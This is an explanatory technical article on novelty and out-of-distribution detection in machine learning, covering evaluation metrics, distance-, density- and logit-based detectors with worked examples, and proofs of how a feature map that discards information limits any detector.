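# Novelty detection for unseen classes and the limits of a single feature space

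## What novelty detection is and what it assumes

Novelty detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning system belongs to an *unseen class*, meaning one that was missing from the system's training data. A class with labelled examples in the training data is a *known class*. For example, an ecologist might train an image classifier to sort camera-trap photographs into fifty species. If the camera then photographs an animal of another species, the classifier will still assign it to one of the fifty, whereas a novelty detector should flag the photograph. *Kernel Null Space Methods for Novelty Detection* (Bodesheim, Freytag and colleagues, 2013) defines the task as a binary decision about whether each new input belongs to any of the known classes or to none.

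A classifier computes one raw score, a *logit*, for each label on a fixed list, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and outputs the label with the highest probability. No label stands for "something else", so all the probability goes to known classes whatever the input is. Adding more labels does not solve this problem. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) points out that SpeciesNet, a wildlife classifier trained on more than 60 million images to recognize about 2,000 species, still cannot identify a species outside its list.

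A classifier can assign a high probability to its chosen class even when the input belongs to none of the classes it was trained on. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested a network that misread only 1.7% of handwritten digits. It gave its chosen digit an average probability of 92% when shown characters from printed typefaces, and 91% when shown random noise. The problem persists with much better features. *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) reports classifiers that correctly named 96% to 98% of known plankton on three data sets, yet gave unseen classes an average confidence of 0.71, 0.82 and 0.77. The errors were uneven, with most bivalves (the clam family) classified as gastropods (snails), so a water sample full of bivalves would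 inflate the snail count. In medicine, a classifier could misidentify a tumour with high confidence, a risk that *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* describes as rare but particularly dangerous.

A detector can still pick out novel inputs that get high confidence, as long as known inputs get higher confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the digit network gave a random digit higher confidence than a random typeface character 85% of the time.

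### Features, scores and thresholds

Almost every detector works in two steps. A *feature map*, written phi, turns the raw input x into a list of numbers, phi(x). For a flower the numbers might be two ruler measurements. For a photograph they are usually the activations of a late layer of a neural network, hundreds or thousands of them. All the lists that phi can produce, together with a way of comparing them, make up the *feature space*. A scoring rule then reduces phi(x) to one number, the *novelty score* S(x), and the detector compares it with a threshold λ:

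- if S(x) ≥ λ, the input counts as novel;
- if S(x) < λ, it counts as known.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) write the decision in this form in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark for these methods. The scoring rule may measure distance, density or the classifier's confidence. If it uses only phi(x), two inputs with the same features get the same score.

Raising the threshold lets more novel inputs through, and lowering it rejects more known ones. Researchers therefore report two measures. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random novel input gets a higher novelty score than a random known one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *FPR@95* (the false positive rate at 95% true positives) is the share of novel inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of known inputs.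 An invented set of 20 known and 5 novel inputs is enough to compute both:

| Novelty score | Known inputs | Novel inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |

AUROC compares every novel input with every known one, which makes 100 pairs. A novel input gets one point for each known input it scores higher than and half a point for each tie. The novel input with score 2 is higher than nine known inputs and ties with six, so it gets 12 points. The one with score 3 gets 15 + 2 = 17, the two with score 4 get 19 each, and the one with score 6 gets 20. The total is 87, so the AUROC is 0.87. For FPR@95, accepting inputs that score below 4 admits 19 of the 20 known inputs, or 95%, and two of the five novel ones, so FPR@95 is 40%.

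A respectable AUROC can thus accompany a threshold that misses two in five novel inputs. The same gap appears in real results. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) cut FPR@95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on one pair of data sets, while AUROC rose only from 0.953 to 0.991.

Papers use the name FPR@95 for two different quantities. Liang and colleagues treat known inputs as the positives, which gives the definition above. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) and Zhang and colleagues treat novel inputs as the positives, so their FPR@95 is the share of known inputs flagged as novel when the detector catches 95% of novel ones. In the table, catching at least 95% of the five novel inputs means catching all five. That takes a threshold of 2, which also flags 11 of the 20 known inputs, or 55%. AUROC is the same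 under both definitions. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) follows the OpenOOD framework, and its best detector averaged an AUROC of 0.88 and an FPR@95 of 40% over four standard image benchmarks.

### Neighbouring tasks

Several research communities have worked on versions of this problem under different names. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) sorts these versions mainly by what kind of change the system should detect and whether it must also identify which known class an input belongs to.

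| Task | What the system should detect | Must it also name the known class? |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Any departure from a predefined normal, in appearance or in class | No |
| Novelty detection | Inputs from classes absent from training | No |
| Open-set recognition | Inputs from classes absent from training | Yes |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection | Inputs from another distribution than the training data, which in practice usually means other classes | Usually |
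| Outlier detection | Items unlike the majority of a data set that is available all at once | No |

Anomaly detection and novelty detection differ partly in how people treat what is detected. A factory that looks for scratched parts treats an anomaly as a fault, whereas the examples a novelty detector finds are often used for further learning. Open-set recognition and OOD detection differ mostly in how researchers build the tests. For open-set recognition, they typically split one data set, for example by training on six of the ten handwritten digits and testing on all ten. For OOD detection, they treat one whole data set as known and others as novel. Yang and colleagues regard the two as the same underlying problem, so evidence from either is relevant to unseen classes.

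Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* that OOD detection has absorbed open-set recognition in work with CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The definition of novelty has also changed in this work, because CLIP learned from such a wide range of material that "absent from training" is hard to apply. An input is now novel if it belongs to none of the class names that the user supplies, so a wolf can count as novel even if CLIP's training images included wolves. An unseen class can also be intelligible, in the sense that a system's features and concepts give it some way to interpret the input.

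Yang and colleagues describe data as draws from a joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. *Covariate shift* changes P(X), the way inputs look, but not their classes, as when a photograph of a dog is blurred. *Semantic shift* changes P(Y), as when a new class appears, and this also changes P(X). A detector that responds to unfamiliar appearance will therefore tend to respond to both shifts, but novelty detection proper concerns semantic shift. For example, a wildlife system trained on daylight photographs should accept a known species in a night-time infrared picture and reject an unseen species in daylight, even though the infrared picture may look stranger. In some high-risk fields, such as medical imaging, developers may want the system to reject inputs with either kind of shift.

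### The shared assumption and Fisher's irises

A novelty score is useful only if unseen classes fall in unusual parts of the feature space. Bodesheim and colleagues state the common assumption that inputs far from the training data in feature space most likely belong to a new class. Their method maps the data into a different space, where each known class becomes a single point, and makes the same assumption there.

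*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) illustrates the assumption with the iris data that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936. The data give four measurements in centimetres for 50 flowers of each of three species: setosa, versicolor and virginica. The feature map here is two of those measurements, sepal length and petal length. The training classes are versicolor and virginica, and setosa is the unseen class. Setosa petals are 1.0 to 1.9 cm long, while the shortest petal in the known species is 3.0 cm.

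We can measure the separation by scoring each flower's novelty as its distance from the nearest known flower, excluding itself. No known flower scores above 0.5 cm, and no setosa flower scores below 1.1 cm. Any threshold between these values classifies all 150 flowers correctly, giving an AUROC of 1 and an FPR@95 of 0.

Without petal length, only sepal length is left to separate the species. Sepal length ranges from 4.3 to 5.8 cm in setosa and from 4.9 to 7.9 cm in the known species, so the ranges overlap. Of the 50 setosa flowers, 33 have the same sepal length, to the millimetre, as some versicolor or virginica flower, so their novelty score is zero. AUROC falls to 0.63. Because so many scores tie, the lowest threshold that accepts at least 95 of the 100 known flowers accepts 99 of them, along with 39 of the 50 setosa flowers (78%).

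Some of this loss comes from the scoring rule. Setosa sepals are generally short, and a score that measures distance from the nearest species average, instead of the nearest single flower, brings AUROC back up to 0.89. This score still accepts 68% of the setosa flowers at the 95% threshold. No rule can distinguish a setosa flower from a versicolor flower with the same sepal length using sepal length alone. Setosa petals are about a third as long as versicolor petals, but the features no longer include petal length.

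The result also depends on which species is unseen. Dietterich and Guyer say that most flowers would still stand out if versicolor or virginica were the novel species. When virginica is unseen and both features are used again, 33 of its 50 flowers are farther from every known flower than any known flower is from its nearest neighbour. The other 17 are not, and one has the same sepal and petal length as a versicolor flower.

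### Near and far novelty

Here, setosa is a *far* novelty and virginica is a *near* one. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses these terms in their usual sense. A near class is closely related to a known class and often looks like it, as a wolf resembles a dog, while a far class is distant in meaning. OpenOOD v1.5 tests classifiers trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The near group for these classifiers contains other everyday objects, and the far group contains digits, textures and scenes.

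These groupings reflect how people see the images or how detectors performed on them, not measured distance in a detector's feature space. Zhang and colleagues found the 1,000 photo classes of ImageNet too varied to group by meaning, so they called a data set near if detectors did badly on it. This definition accounts for part of the gap between near and far results. A detector that uses the highest class probability had an AUROC of 0.76 on the near group and 0.85 on the far group. On CIFAR-100, where the groups are based on image content, the same method did slightly better on the near group, 0.80 against 0.78. Far groups also tend to differ in style. *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, deliberately gave them an obvious covariate shift as well as new classes, so a detector can do well on them by reacting to style.

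*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) used CLIP's features to measure the distance between ImageNet and four image collections traditionally treated as far from it. The test scored each picture by its similarity to the closest of 25,000 ImageNet pictures. A threshold that accepted 95% of other ImageNet pictures also accepted 93.7% to 99.3% of pictures from the far collections, so the score separated them no better than chance, or only slightly better. One picture in the far collections was the same photograph as one in ImageNet. This result applies to one simple score in one feature space. Zhang and colleagues used a different network's features and got an AUROC of 0.90 from nearest-neighbour distance on a far group that includes two of the same four collections. A class's distance depends at least as much on the feature map as on the class itself.

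Some recent work relies on a weaker form of the assumption. *CUBE* (2026), a method for recognising insect species, is based on the premise that a difficult unknown species may lie close to known ones and only has to fall outside the boundary of the particular species it resembles. The features must still capture some difference between the two. With sepal length alone, any boundary that includes every versicolor and virginica flower also includes 33 setosa flowers.

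## How detectors score an input in one feature space

Drawing a boundary around the known data, as CUBE does for each insect species, is one of the older ways to detect novelty. A *one-class* method learns only from examples of the known data and tries to enclose them tightly. Support vector data description (SVDD), for instance, finds the smallest sphere that contains the training features, usually leaving a few stragglers outside. If the sphere has centre m and radius R, the novelty score is

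S(x) = ‖phi(x) − m‖² − R²

where the double bars mean ordinary straight-line distance. A positive score puts the input outside the sphere. As before, a higher score means a more novel input, although many papers use the opposite sign.

Few data sets are round, so these methods usually add a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two inputs are and is equivalent to an inner product in a much larger feature space. A sphere in the larger space can correspond to an irregular boundary in the original one. The one-class support vector machine (SVM) also uses a kernel, but it separates the training data from the origin of the larger space by the widest possible gap. It gives the same results as SVDD if the kernel assigns every input the same similarity to itself.

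With several known classes, a developer can draw one boundary around all of them or one around each. A single boundary also encloses the empty space between classes, where an unseen class may fall. Bodesheim and colleagues compared the two options on photographs of five known object classes, using counts of small image patterns as features. With the better of two kernels, SVDD's median AUROC was 0.57 with a single boundary and 0.63 with one per class.

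### Kernel null space

Separate boundaries give each class its own score, and these scores may not be on the same scale. Bodesheim and colleagues' kernel null space method replaces these scores with distances in one shared space. It learns in three steps from labelled examples of the known classes.

1. Find directions w in the feature space along which the examples of each class do not vary at all, while the classes differ from each other. If S_w measures the spread within classes and S_b the spread between them, the conditions are wᵀS_w w = 0 and wᵀS_b w > 0. For C classes there are C − 1 such directions, as long as the space has at least as many dimensions as there are training examples. The kernel supplies the extra dimensions.
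2. Project the training data onto these directions. Each class c collapses into a single point, t_c.
3. Project the new input in the same way, to a point t(x), and measure its distance from the nearest class point: S(x) = min over c of ‖t(x) − t_c‖.

Suppose, in an invented example with two features and no kernel, that class A has training examples at (1, 0) and (3, 0), and class B has them at (1, 4) and (3, 4). The first feature varies within each class and the second does not, so the method keeps only the second. Class A becomes the point 0 and class B the point 4. A new input at (2, 2) has a score of 2, the highest possible for an input between the two classes. An input at (50, 0) is far from every training example but has a score of 0, because the method has discarded the only feature in which the input is unusual.

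On the five-class photographs, kernel null space reached an AUROC of 0.73, against 0.66 for the best one-class method. It performs less well with many classes. On ImageNet photographs, its AUROC was 0.68 with five known classes and 0.66 with ten. In *Novelty Detection in MultiClass Scenarios with Incomplete Set of Class Labels*, Vinokurov and Weinshall (2016) report a pronounced drop by 60 classes and suggest that each added class uses up some of the remaining directions.

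### Distances in a network's features

Kernel null space throws away the variation within a class. The *Mahalanobis distance* keeps it but gives it less weight. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, describe the form that Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018. Here phi(x) is the output of the last network layer before the logits. From labelled training data, the method computes the average feature vector μ_c of each known class, and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that records how the features vary together around those averages. The score is

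S(x) = min over c of (phi(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (phi(x) − μ_c)

A high score means that the input is far from every class average, relative to how much known inputs normally vary in that direction.

Fisher's irises show the effect of Σ. Versicolor and virginica are again the known classes, and sepal and petal length the features. The average versicolor flower measures 5.94 and 4.26 cm, and the average virginica flower 6.59 and 5.55 cm. Around these averages, sepal length has a variance of 0.33 and petal length a variance of 0.26. Their covariance is 0.24, because flowers with long sepals tend to have long petals. If a flower's sepal differs from a class average by u cm and its petal by v cm, the formula becomes

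(0.26u² − 0.48uv + 0.33v²) / 0.0282

where 0.0282 is 0.33 × 0.26 − 0.24². Now compare two flowers that are both 0.71 cm from the versicolor average. One has a sepal and a petal that are each 0.5 cm longer than average, and it scores 1.0. The other has a sepal 0.5 cm longer and a petal 0.5 cm shorter, and it scores 9.5, because the known species rarely combine a long sepal with a short petal. An average setosa flower scores about 55.

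The Mahalanobis method assumes that each class forms a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Müller and Hein found that many networks violate this assumption, mainly because the lengths of their feature vectors vary too much. In one such network, SwinV2-B, inputs with longer vectors had higher novelty scores, whether or not their classes were known. Plain black images often produce short vectors, which explains why Mahalanobis detectors sometimes accept them. The remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing anything else. On NINCO, a set of images that people checked to confirm they contained no ImageNet classes, this cut SwinV2-B's FPR@95 from 58% to 31%.

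Two variants of the Mahalanobis distance use a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. The *relative* Mahalanobis distance subtracts the input's distance to this Gaussian from its standard Mahalanobis distance, which helps detect unseen classes close to the known ones. A label-free version uses only the distance to this Gaussian. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the label-free version matched or slightly exceeded a more elaborate detector on features from DINOv3, a large network trained on unlabelled photographs.

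Nearest-neighbour methods make no assumption about the shape of a class. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, store the feature vectors of all the training inputs, each divided by its length. For a new input with normalised vector z, the score is the distance to the k-th closest stored vector:

S(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

The detector learns nothing beyond the vectors it stores, and its score does not use the labels. A high score means that fewer than k training inputs lie nearby. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They chose nearest-neighbour distance partly because the features of each class had failed a statistical test of whether they were Gaussian. They also found that it worked poorly on the unnormalised features of a standard classifier, so normalisation mattered here too.

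Stored vectors from training inputs with extreme features can cause errors, because they may lie closer to an unseen class than to typical known inputs. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) pulls extreme values back to a limit around each feature's average. On the paper's near test set, this lowered the nearest-neighbour method's FPR@95 by 5.65 percentage points.

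### Density and reconstruction

A density model estimates how common each part of the feature space is among known inputs. Its score is high where known inputs are rare:

S(x) = −log p(phi(x))

One classical density model, the Parzen estimator, places a small bump of probability on each training example and averages the bumps. The Mahalanobis detector is implicitly a density model too, because the logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus half the Mahalanobis distance as defined above. Since all classes share Σ, they also share the constant, so the nearest class is the one that gives the input the highest density.

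Deep generative models can estimate the density of raw pixels without a separate feature map, so in principle they leave no information out. However, *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research showing that these densities are unreliable for detecting novelty. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also states that plain likelihoods do not work well, and mentions ratios of two likelihoods as an alternative. Pixels record much that is unrelated to class, such as lighting and background. Mondal and colleagues suggest that researchers use network features because these contain less irrelevant variation and so cause fewer false alarms.

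Reconstruction methods learn to compress known inputs and rebuild them. The usual tool is an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks trained together on known inputs, without labels. An encoder e turns the input into a short code, and a decoder g turns the code back into an input. The score is the reconstruction error:

S(x) = ‖x − g(e(x))‖²

A high score means the patterns learned from known inputs are not enough to rebuild the input. For example, suppose all the training inputs are pairs of equal numbers between 1 and 3. An autoencoder could store each pair as one number and output that number twice. The input (1, 3) would come back as (2, 2), with an error of 2. But (9, 9) would come back perfectly and score 0, although no training input was close to it. A model that learns a general way to rebuild inputs can therefore also rebuild some novel ones.

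### Scores from the logits

A standard classifier offers a cheaper option, because it already computes logits. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, f_c(x) = w_c · phi(x) + b_c, with weights that the network learned in order to tell the known classes apart. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the total. Three scores use these numbers without any further training:

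- maximum softmax probability: S(x) = −max over c of p_c(x);
- maximum logit: S(x) = −max over c of f_c(x);
- energy: S(x) = −log(exp f₁(x) + … + exp f_C(x)).

Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced the maximum-softmax score as a baseline in 2016. If scores are signed so that higher means more novel, a high maximum-softmax score means that the classifier is unsure which known class to choose. A high maximum-logit score means that no class has strong support. The energy score is similar to the maximum-logit score, but it adds up the support for all classes.

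Three invented sets of logits show how the scores differ. The table lists each quantity without its minus sign, so low values indicate novelty.

| Logits | Maximum probability | Maximum logit | Energy, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 1 | 0.9995 | 10 | 10.0005 |
| 3, −5, −6 | 0.9995 | 3 | 3.0005 |
| 10, 10, 1 | 0.5000 | 10 | 10.69 |

The first two inputs have the same maximum probability because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and in both cases the highest logit exceeds the others by 8 and 9. The second input has much weaker support for its best class, but softmax removes that information. The third input has strong support for two classes, so it looks novel under maximum probability but familiar, though ambiguous, under the other scores.

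Liu and colleagues, who proposed the energy score in 2020, derive the relationship exactly:

log(maximum probability) = maximum logit + energy

For the first input, the maximum logit plus the energy is 10 − 10.0005 = −0.0005, which is the logarithm of the maximum probability, 0.9995. Known inputs tend to have a higher maximum logit and a lower energy, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between known and novel inputs. Liu and colleagues give an example from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. A known image and a photograph of a house number had maximum probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

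Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) found in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that the maximum logit beat earlier methods when there were many classes, and it then became a standard baseline for that setting. It probably works because it reflects how strongly an input activates familiar features. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) improved on it in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* by adding some of the next-highest logits.

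Other methods alter the features before computing the logits and the energy. ReAct caps unusually large activations, which tend to occur with novel inputs. ASH sets small activations to zero. Mondal and colleagues call these *feature-shaping* methods. They change how much different parts of phi(x) contribute to the score but add no new measurement of the input.

### OpenMax

OpenMax adds a label for "something else" to the classifier. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, based it on the observation that logits form patterns. An image of a hammerhead shark also produces fairly high logits for great white sharks and other large fish, but not for baseballs. An input with a high hammerhead logit but low logits for these related classes is suspicious. The method therefore uses the whole list of logits as the feature vector.

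1. For each known class, average the logit vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far those images lie from their class average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the largest 20.
3. For a new input, take the α classes with the highest logits and measure the distance d from each class average. The fitted distribution gives F(d), the estimated probability that the input is an outlier for that class.
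4. Reduce the logit of the class ranked i-th by the fraction F(d) × (α − i)/α, and add the amounts removed to form a logit for a new "unknown" class.
5. Apply softmax to all the logits, including the new one. Reject the input if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

Suppose the logits are again (10, 2, 1), with α = 3, and the pattern is unusual enough for all three classes that F(d) is 0.9 for each. The top logit loses 0.9 × 2/3, or 60%, and drops to 4. The second loses 30% and drops to 1.4, and the third stays at 1. The unknown class receives 6 + 0.6 = 6.6. After softmax, "unknown" has a probability of 92%, whereas ordinary softmax gave the top class 99.95%.

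Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early image network, with 50,000 images of known classes, 15,000 images from unseen classes and 15,000 synthetic images designed to fool a classifier. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than the best threshold on softmax probability did. They also proved that OpenMax limits the risk of accepting inputs whose logit vectors are far from those of the training data. They expected it to miss unseen classes that are close variants of known ones, since these can produce nearly the same pattern of logits.

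### Which methods are still in use

The baselines in recent papers are a fair guide to which methods researchers still take seriously. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 detectors, and *TriScore* (2026) tests its method against 15. Both sets include maximum probability, maximum logit, energy, feature shaping and nearest neighbours, but leave out one-class boundaries, kernel null space, OpenMax and autoencoders.

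Mahalanobis distance remains one of the strongest methods. With normalised features, it was the best method for 30 of the 44 ImageNet networks that Müller and Hein tested, and it or a closely related method was best for six of the eight classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues compared. ViM, which *SABRE* (2026) lists among the main distance methods, still uses reconstruction error but computes it on network features instead of pixels. It measures the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data and combines it with the logits. No method is best in every case, and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes the rankings as unstable across data sets, networks and training procedures.

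### The common form

Nearly all these scores have the form S(x) = s(phi(x)), where the scoring rule s uses only the features phi(x). The main question for each method is whether its score depends on anything about the input besides those features.

| Method | Space | Anything else about the input? |
|---|---|---|
| One-class boundaries, kernel null space | Chosen features, often enlarged by a kernel | No |
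| Mahalanobis, nearest neighbour | Late layer of a network | No |
| Maximum probability, maximum logit, energy, OpenMax | Logits, computed from a late layer | No |
| Density of pixels | Raw pixels | No |
| Autoencoder | Learned code | Yes, the raw input |
| ODIN | Late layer of a network | Yes, the features of a slightly altered copy |

An autoencoder's score depends on the input itself as well as its code. Two images with the same code have the same reconstruction but can differ from it by different amounts. In the earlier example, (2, 2) and (1, 3) share the code 2 but have errors of 0 and 2. The error is computed in the raw input space, so the score fits the common form only if phi(x) is x itself. Pixel density also fits the form only under that condition.

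Any score fits this form if phi(x) can be the whole input. The form is restrictive only when phi(x) discards information, as network features do. A method that uses raw pixels avoids that loss, but it still needs a rule that separates unseen classes from irrelevant changes, and past results with pixel density models suggest that such a rule is hard to find.

ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, is a smaller exception because it adjusts the input slightly to raise the classifier's confidence and then scores the adjusted copy. This tests how the features respond near the input, but both steps use the same feature map.

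Scores based on logits use less information than scores based on features. If the feature vector changes in a direction orthogonal to every class's weight vector, all the logits stay the same. Maximum probability, maximum logit, energy and OpenMax therefore cannot detect the change, but a distance score computed on the features can.

### Why detectors use one common space

Detectors use phi(x) partly because a trained classifier already computes it for every input, so using it adds little work and leaves the classifier unchanged. Müller and Hein point out that retraining is usually not feasible for the best networks, which were trained on very large data sets that may not be public.

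Comparing an input's distances to different classes also requires describing every class with the same features. Suppose a system described versicolor by its petal length in centimetres and virginica by its colour on a scale from 0 to 255. If a new flower were 2 centimetres from the versicolor average and 3 colour units from the virginica average, there would be no way to tell from those distances which species it was closer to.

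A single threshold requires scores on the same scale. Bodesheim and colleagues warn that pooling scores from separate class models combines measurements from different spaces, which can cause errors unless the scores are scaled properly. Their method did better than pooled one-class models, but the methods also differed in other ways, so the result does not show how much the shared space helped. OpenMax handles differences in scale by converting each class's distances into probabilities.

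Even within one feature space, distances are not fully comparable across classes. When Müller and Hein set a threshold that accepted 95% of known images in SwinV2-B's original feature space, the rejected images came from only 634 of the 1,000 known classes. If distances were comparable, the rejections would have been spread evenly across all the classes. Normalising the features raised the number of classes with rejected images to 728.

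Choosing other features is hard mainly because there is no training data from unseen classes. A developer who has only versicolor and virginica flowers can find out which measurements distinguish those two species, but not which will distinguish the next species to appear. Training a classifier has the same limitation, since it favors features that separate the known classes.

Some methods use substitutes for the missing data. Bendale and Boult suggest tuning OpenMax's settings on a sample of images from outside the known classes, and an optional version of Liu and colleagues' energy method retrains the classifier on a large collection of unrelated images. Vinokurov and Weinshall treat about a tenth of the known classes as novel, train a classifier on the rest, and record how its confidence differs between the two groups. They repeat this with different groups and combine the resulting detectors'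 votes on each new input. Each detector receives only the ratio of the classifier's two highest confidences for the input and the typical ratio for the class it chose. The procedure therefore learns how to interpret existing confidences and does not look for new features.

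## Proofs about what a feature map can hide

A scoring rule that uses only the features cannot recover a difference that they leave out. If an input x from a known class and an input x′ from an unseen class have the same features, the rule gives them the same score.

1. By assumption, phi(x) = phi(x′).
2. The detector computes its score from the features alone, so S(x) = s(phi(x)) = s(phi(x′)) = S(x′).
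3. Both scores fall on the same side of any threshold λ. The detector accepts both inputs or rejects both, and either way it is wrong about one of them.

The argument holds for any scoring rule s, including a distance, a density or a large network trained on the features. Combining a hundred scores does not help. Adding randomness does not help either, because both inputs then have the same chance of rejection. The proof also covers scores based on logits, since a classifier computes its logits from the features. For example, no score computed from sepal length alone can separate the setosa flowers from known flowers with the same sepal length. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) draws the same conclusion for neural networks, and reports one whose features for unseen dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats.

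Two photographs rarely have exactly the same features when the feature map has hundreds of dimensions. If their features are close, how much their scores can differ depends on how steep the scoring rule is. A rule whose output changes by at most L per unit of distance in feature space gives inputs x and x′ scores that differ by at most L‖phi(x) − phi(x′)‖. A steeper rule could separate them, but a developer would have to know in which direction to make it steep, and has no examples of the unseen class to learn this from.

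### From pairs of inputs to whole classes

One matching pair does little harm. The damage depends on how much of the unseen class overlaps with the known classes. Let P be the distribution of known inputs and Q the distribution of unseen ones. A detector that accepts the inputs in a set A accepts a share P(A) of known inputs and a share Q(A) of unseen ones. The largest gap that any set can achieve is the *total variation distance*:

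TV(P, Q) = max over A of (P(A) − Q(A))

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

A detector that uses features accepts some region B of the feature space, which amounts to accepting every input whose features fall in B. So every feature-based detector is also a detector on raw inputs. The reverse is not true, because no region B can include x and exclude x′ if they share the same features. Feature-based detectors therefore have fewer sets to choose from, and a maximum over fewer sets cannot be larger:

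TV(P_phi, Q_phi) ≤ TV(P, Q)

where P_phi and Q_phi are the distributions of the features. This is one form of the *data-processing inequality*. Xie, in lecture slides on information theory, gives another form in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If T(X) is any statistic computed from data X, then I(θ; T(X)) ≤ I(θ; X). Here θ would be the fact of whether the input is known or unseen, and T would be the feature map. The two sides are equal if T(X) is *sufficient*, meaning that it keeps everything the data reveal about θ.

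The total variation (TV) between known and unseen features limits both of the usual measures. FPR@95 cannot be lower than 0.95 − TV, and AUROC cannot be higher than 1/2 + TV − TV²/2. If TV is 0.1, no score can have an FPR@95 below 85% or an AUROC above 0.595. The AUROC formula appears in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), which treats it as the exact AUROC of the best detector, although in general it is only an upper limit.

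A network computes each layer from the one before, so the inequality applies at every step, and even the best possible detector can't separate known from unseen inputs better using a layer than using the pixels. That detector would have to know both P and Q. A real detector has a fixed scoring rule, which in practice works badly on raw pixels, and processing can make the information easier for that rule to use. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) makes this point about language models, whose representation of a sentence contains no information that the sentence lacks but is much more useful to other models.

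### A coordinate that classification does not need

Suppose each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. Two equally common known classes are centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The unseen class is split evenly between two groups, centred at (−2, 6) and (2, 6). The inputs form a round Gaussian cloud around each centre, with a variance of 1 in each coordinate.

To classify a known input, only x₁ matters. The logarithm of the odds that the input belongs to the right-hand class is

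((x₁ + 2)² − (x₁ − 2)²)/2 = 4x₁

and x₂ cancels out. Choosing the class by the sign of x₁ is correct 97.7% of the time, and no rule that also uses x₂ can do better. A feature map that keeps only x₁ is therefore ideal for classification.

The same map is useless for novelty detection. Among both known and unseen inputs, half have an x₁ drawn from a Gaussian around −2 and half from a Gaussian around 2. The feature distributions are identical, so the total variation between them is 0 and every novelty score computed from x₁ has an AUROC of 0.5. A threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs also accepts 95% of unseen ones. These numbers would be the same if the unseen class were at a height of 6,000 instead of 6.

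With both coordinates, distance to the nearest known centre is enough to separate unseen inputs from known ones. At least 95% of known inputs lie within 2.45 of a centre, and fewer than 2 in 10,000 unseen inputs do. The AUROC is above 0.9999.

The example also shows why discarding information can sometimes help. If we add 1,000 more coordinates of noise, each with a variance of 1 and the same distribution for every class, the AUROC of the distance score drops to about 0.71 because the score includes them. The best possible detector would ignore them and perform as before. A feature map that removed the noise and kept x₂ would restore the original result, but one that also removed x₂ would lower the AUROC to 0.5. A developer who has only known inputs cannot tell these two cases apart, because among known inputs x₂ is also noise with a variance of 1.

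### Why training may remove the coordinate

The example would matter less if classifiers kept the second coordinate anyway. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove that an idealised form of training removes it. They assume that the network learns features z that minimise

I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

where y is the label and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term grows with everything the features record about the input, and the second rewards only what helps to predict the label. Among known inputs in the example, x₂ is independent of both x₁ and the label. Recording any of it would raise the first term and leave the second unchanged, so the best features contain no information about x₂.

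The theorem concerns *domain features*, properties that all the training images share, such as being an X-ray. These features don't help distinguish one disease from another, so training doesn't push a network to encode them, even though they would immediately show that a photograph of something else is novel. The paper gives the informal example of Barney, a purple cartoon character, which a network might classify as a dinosaur because it ignores the colour.

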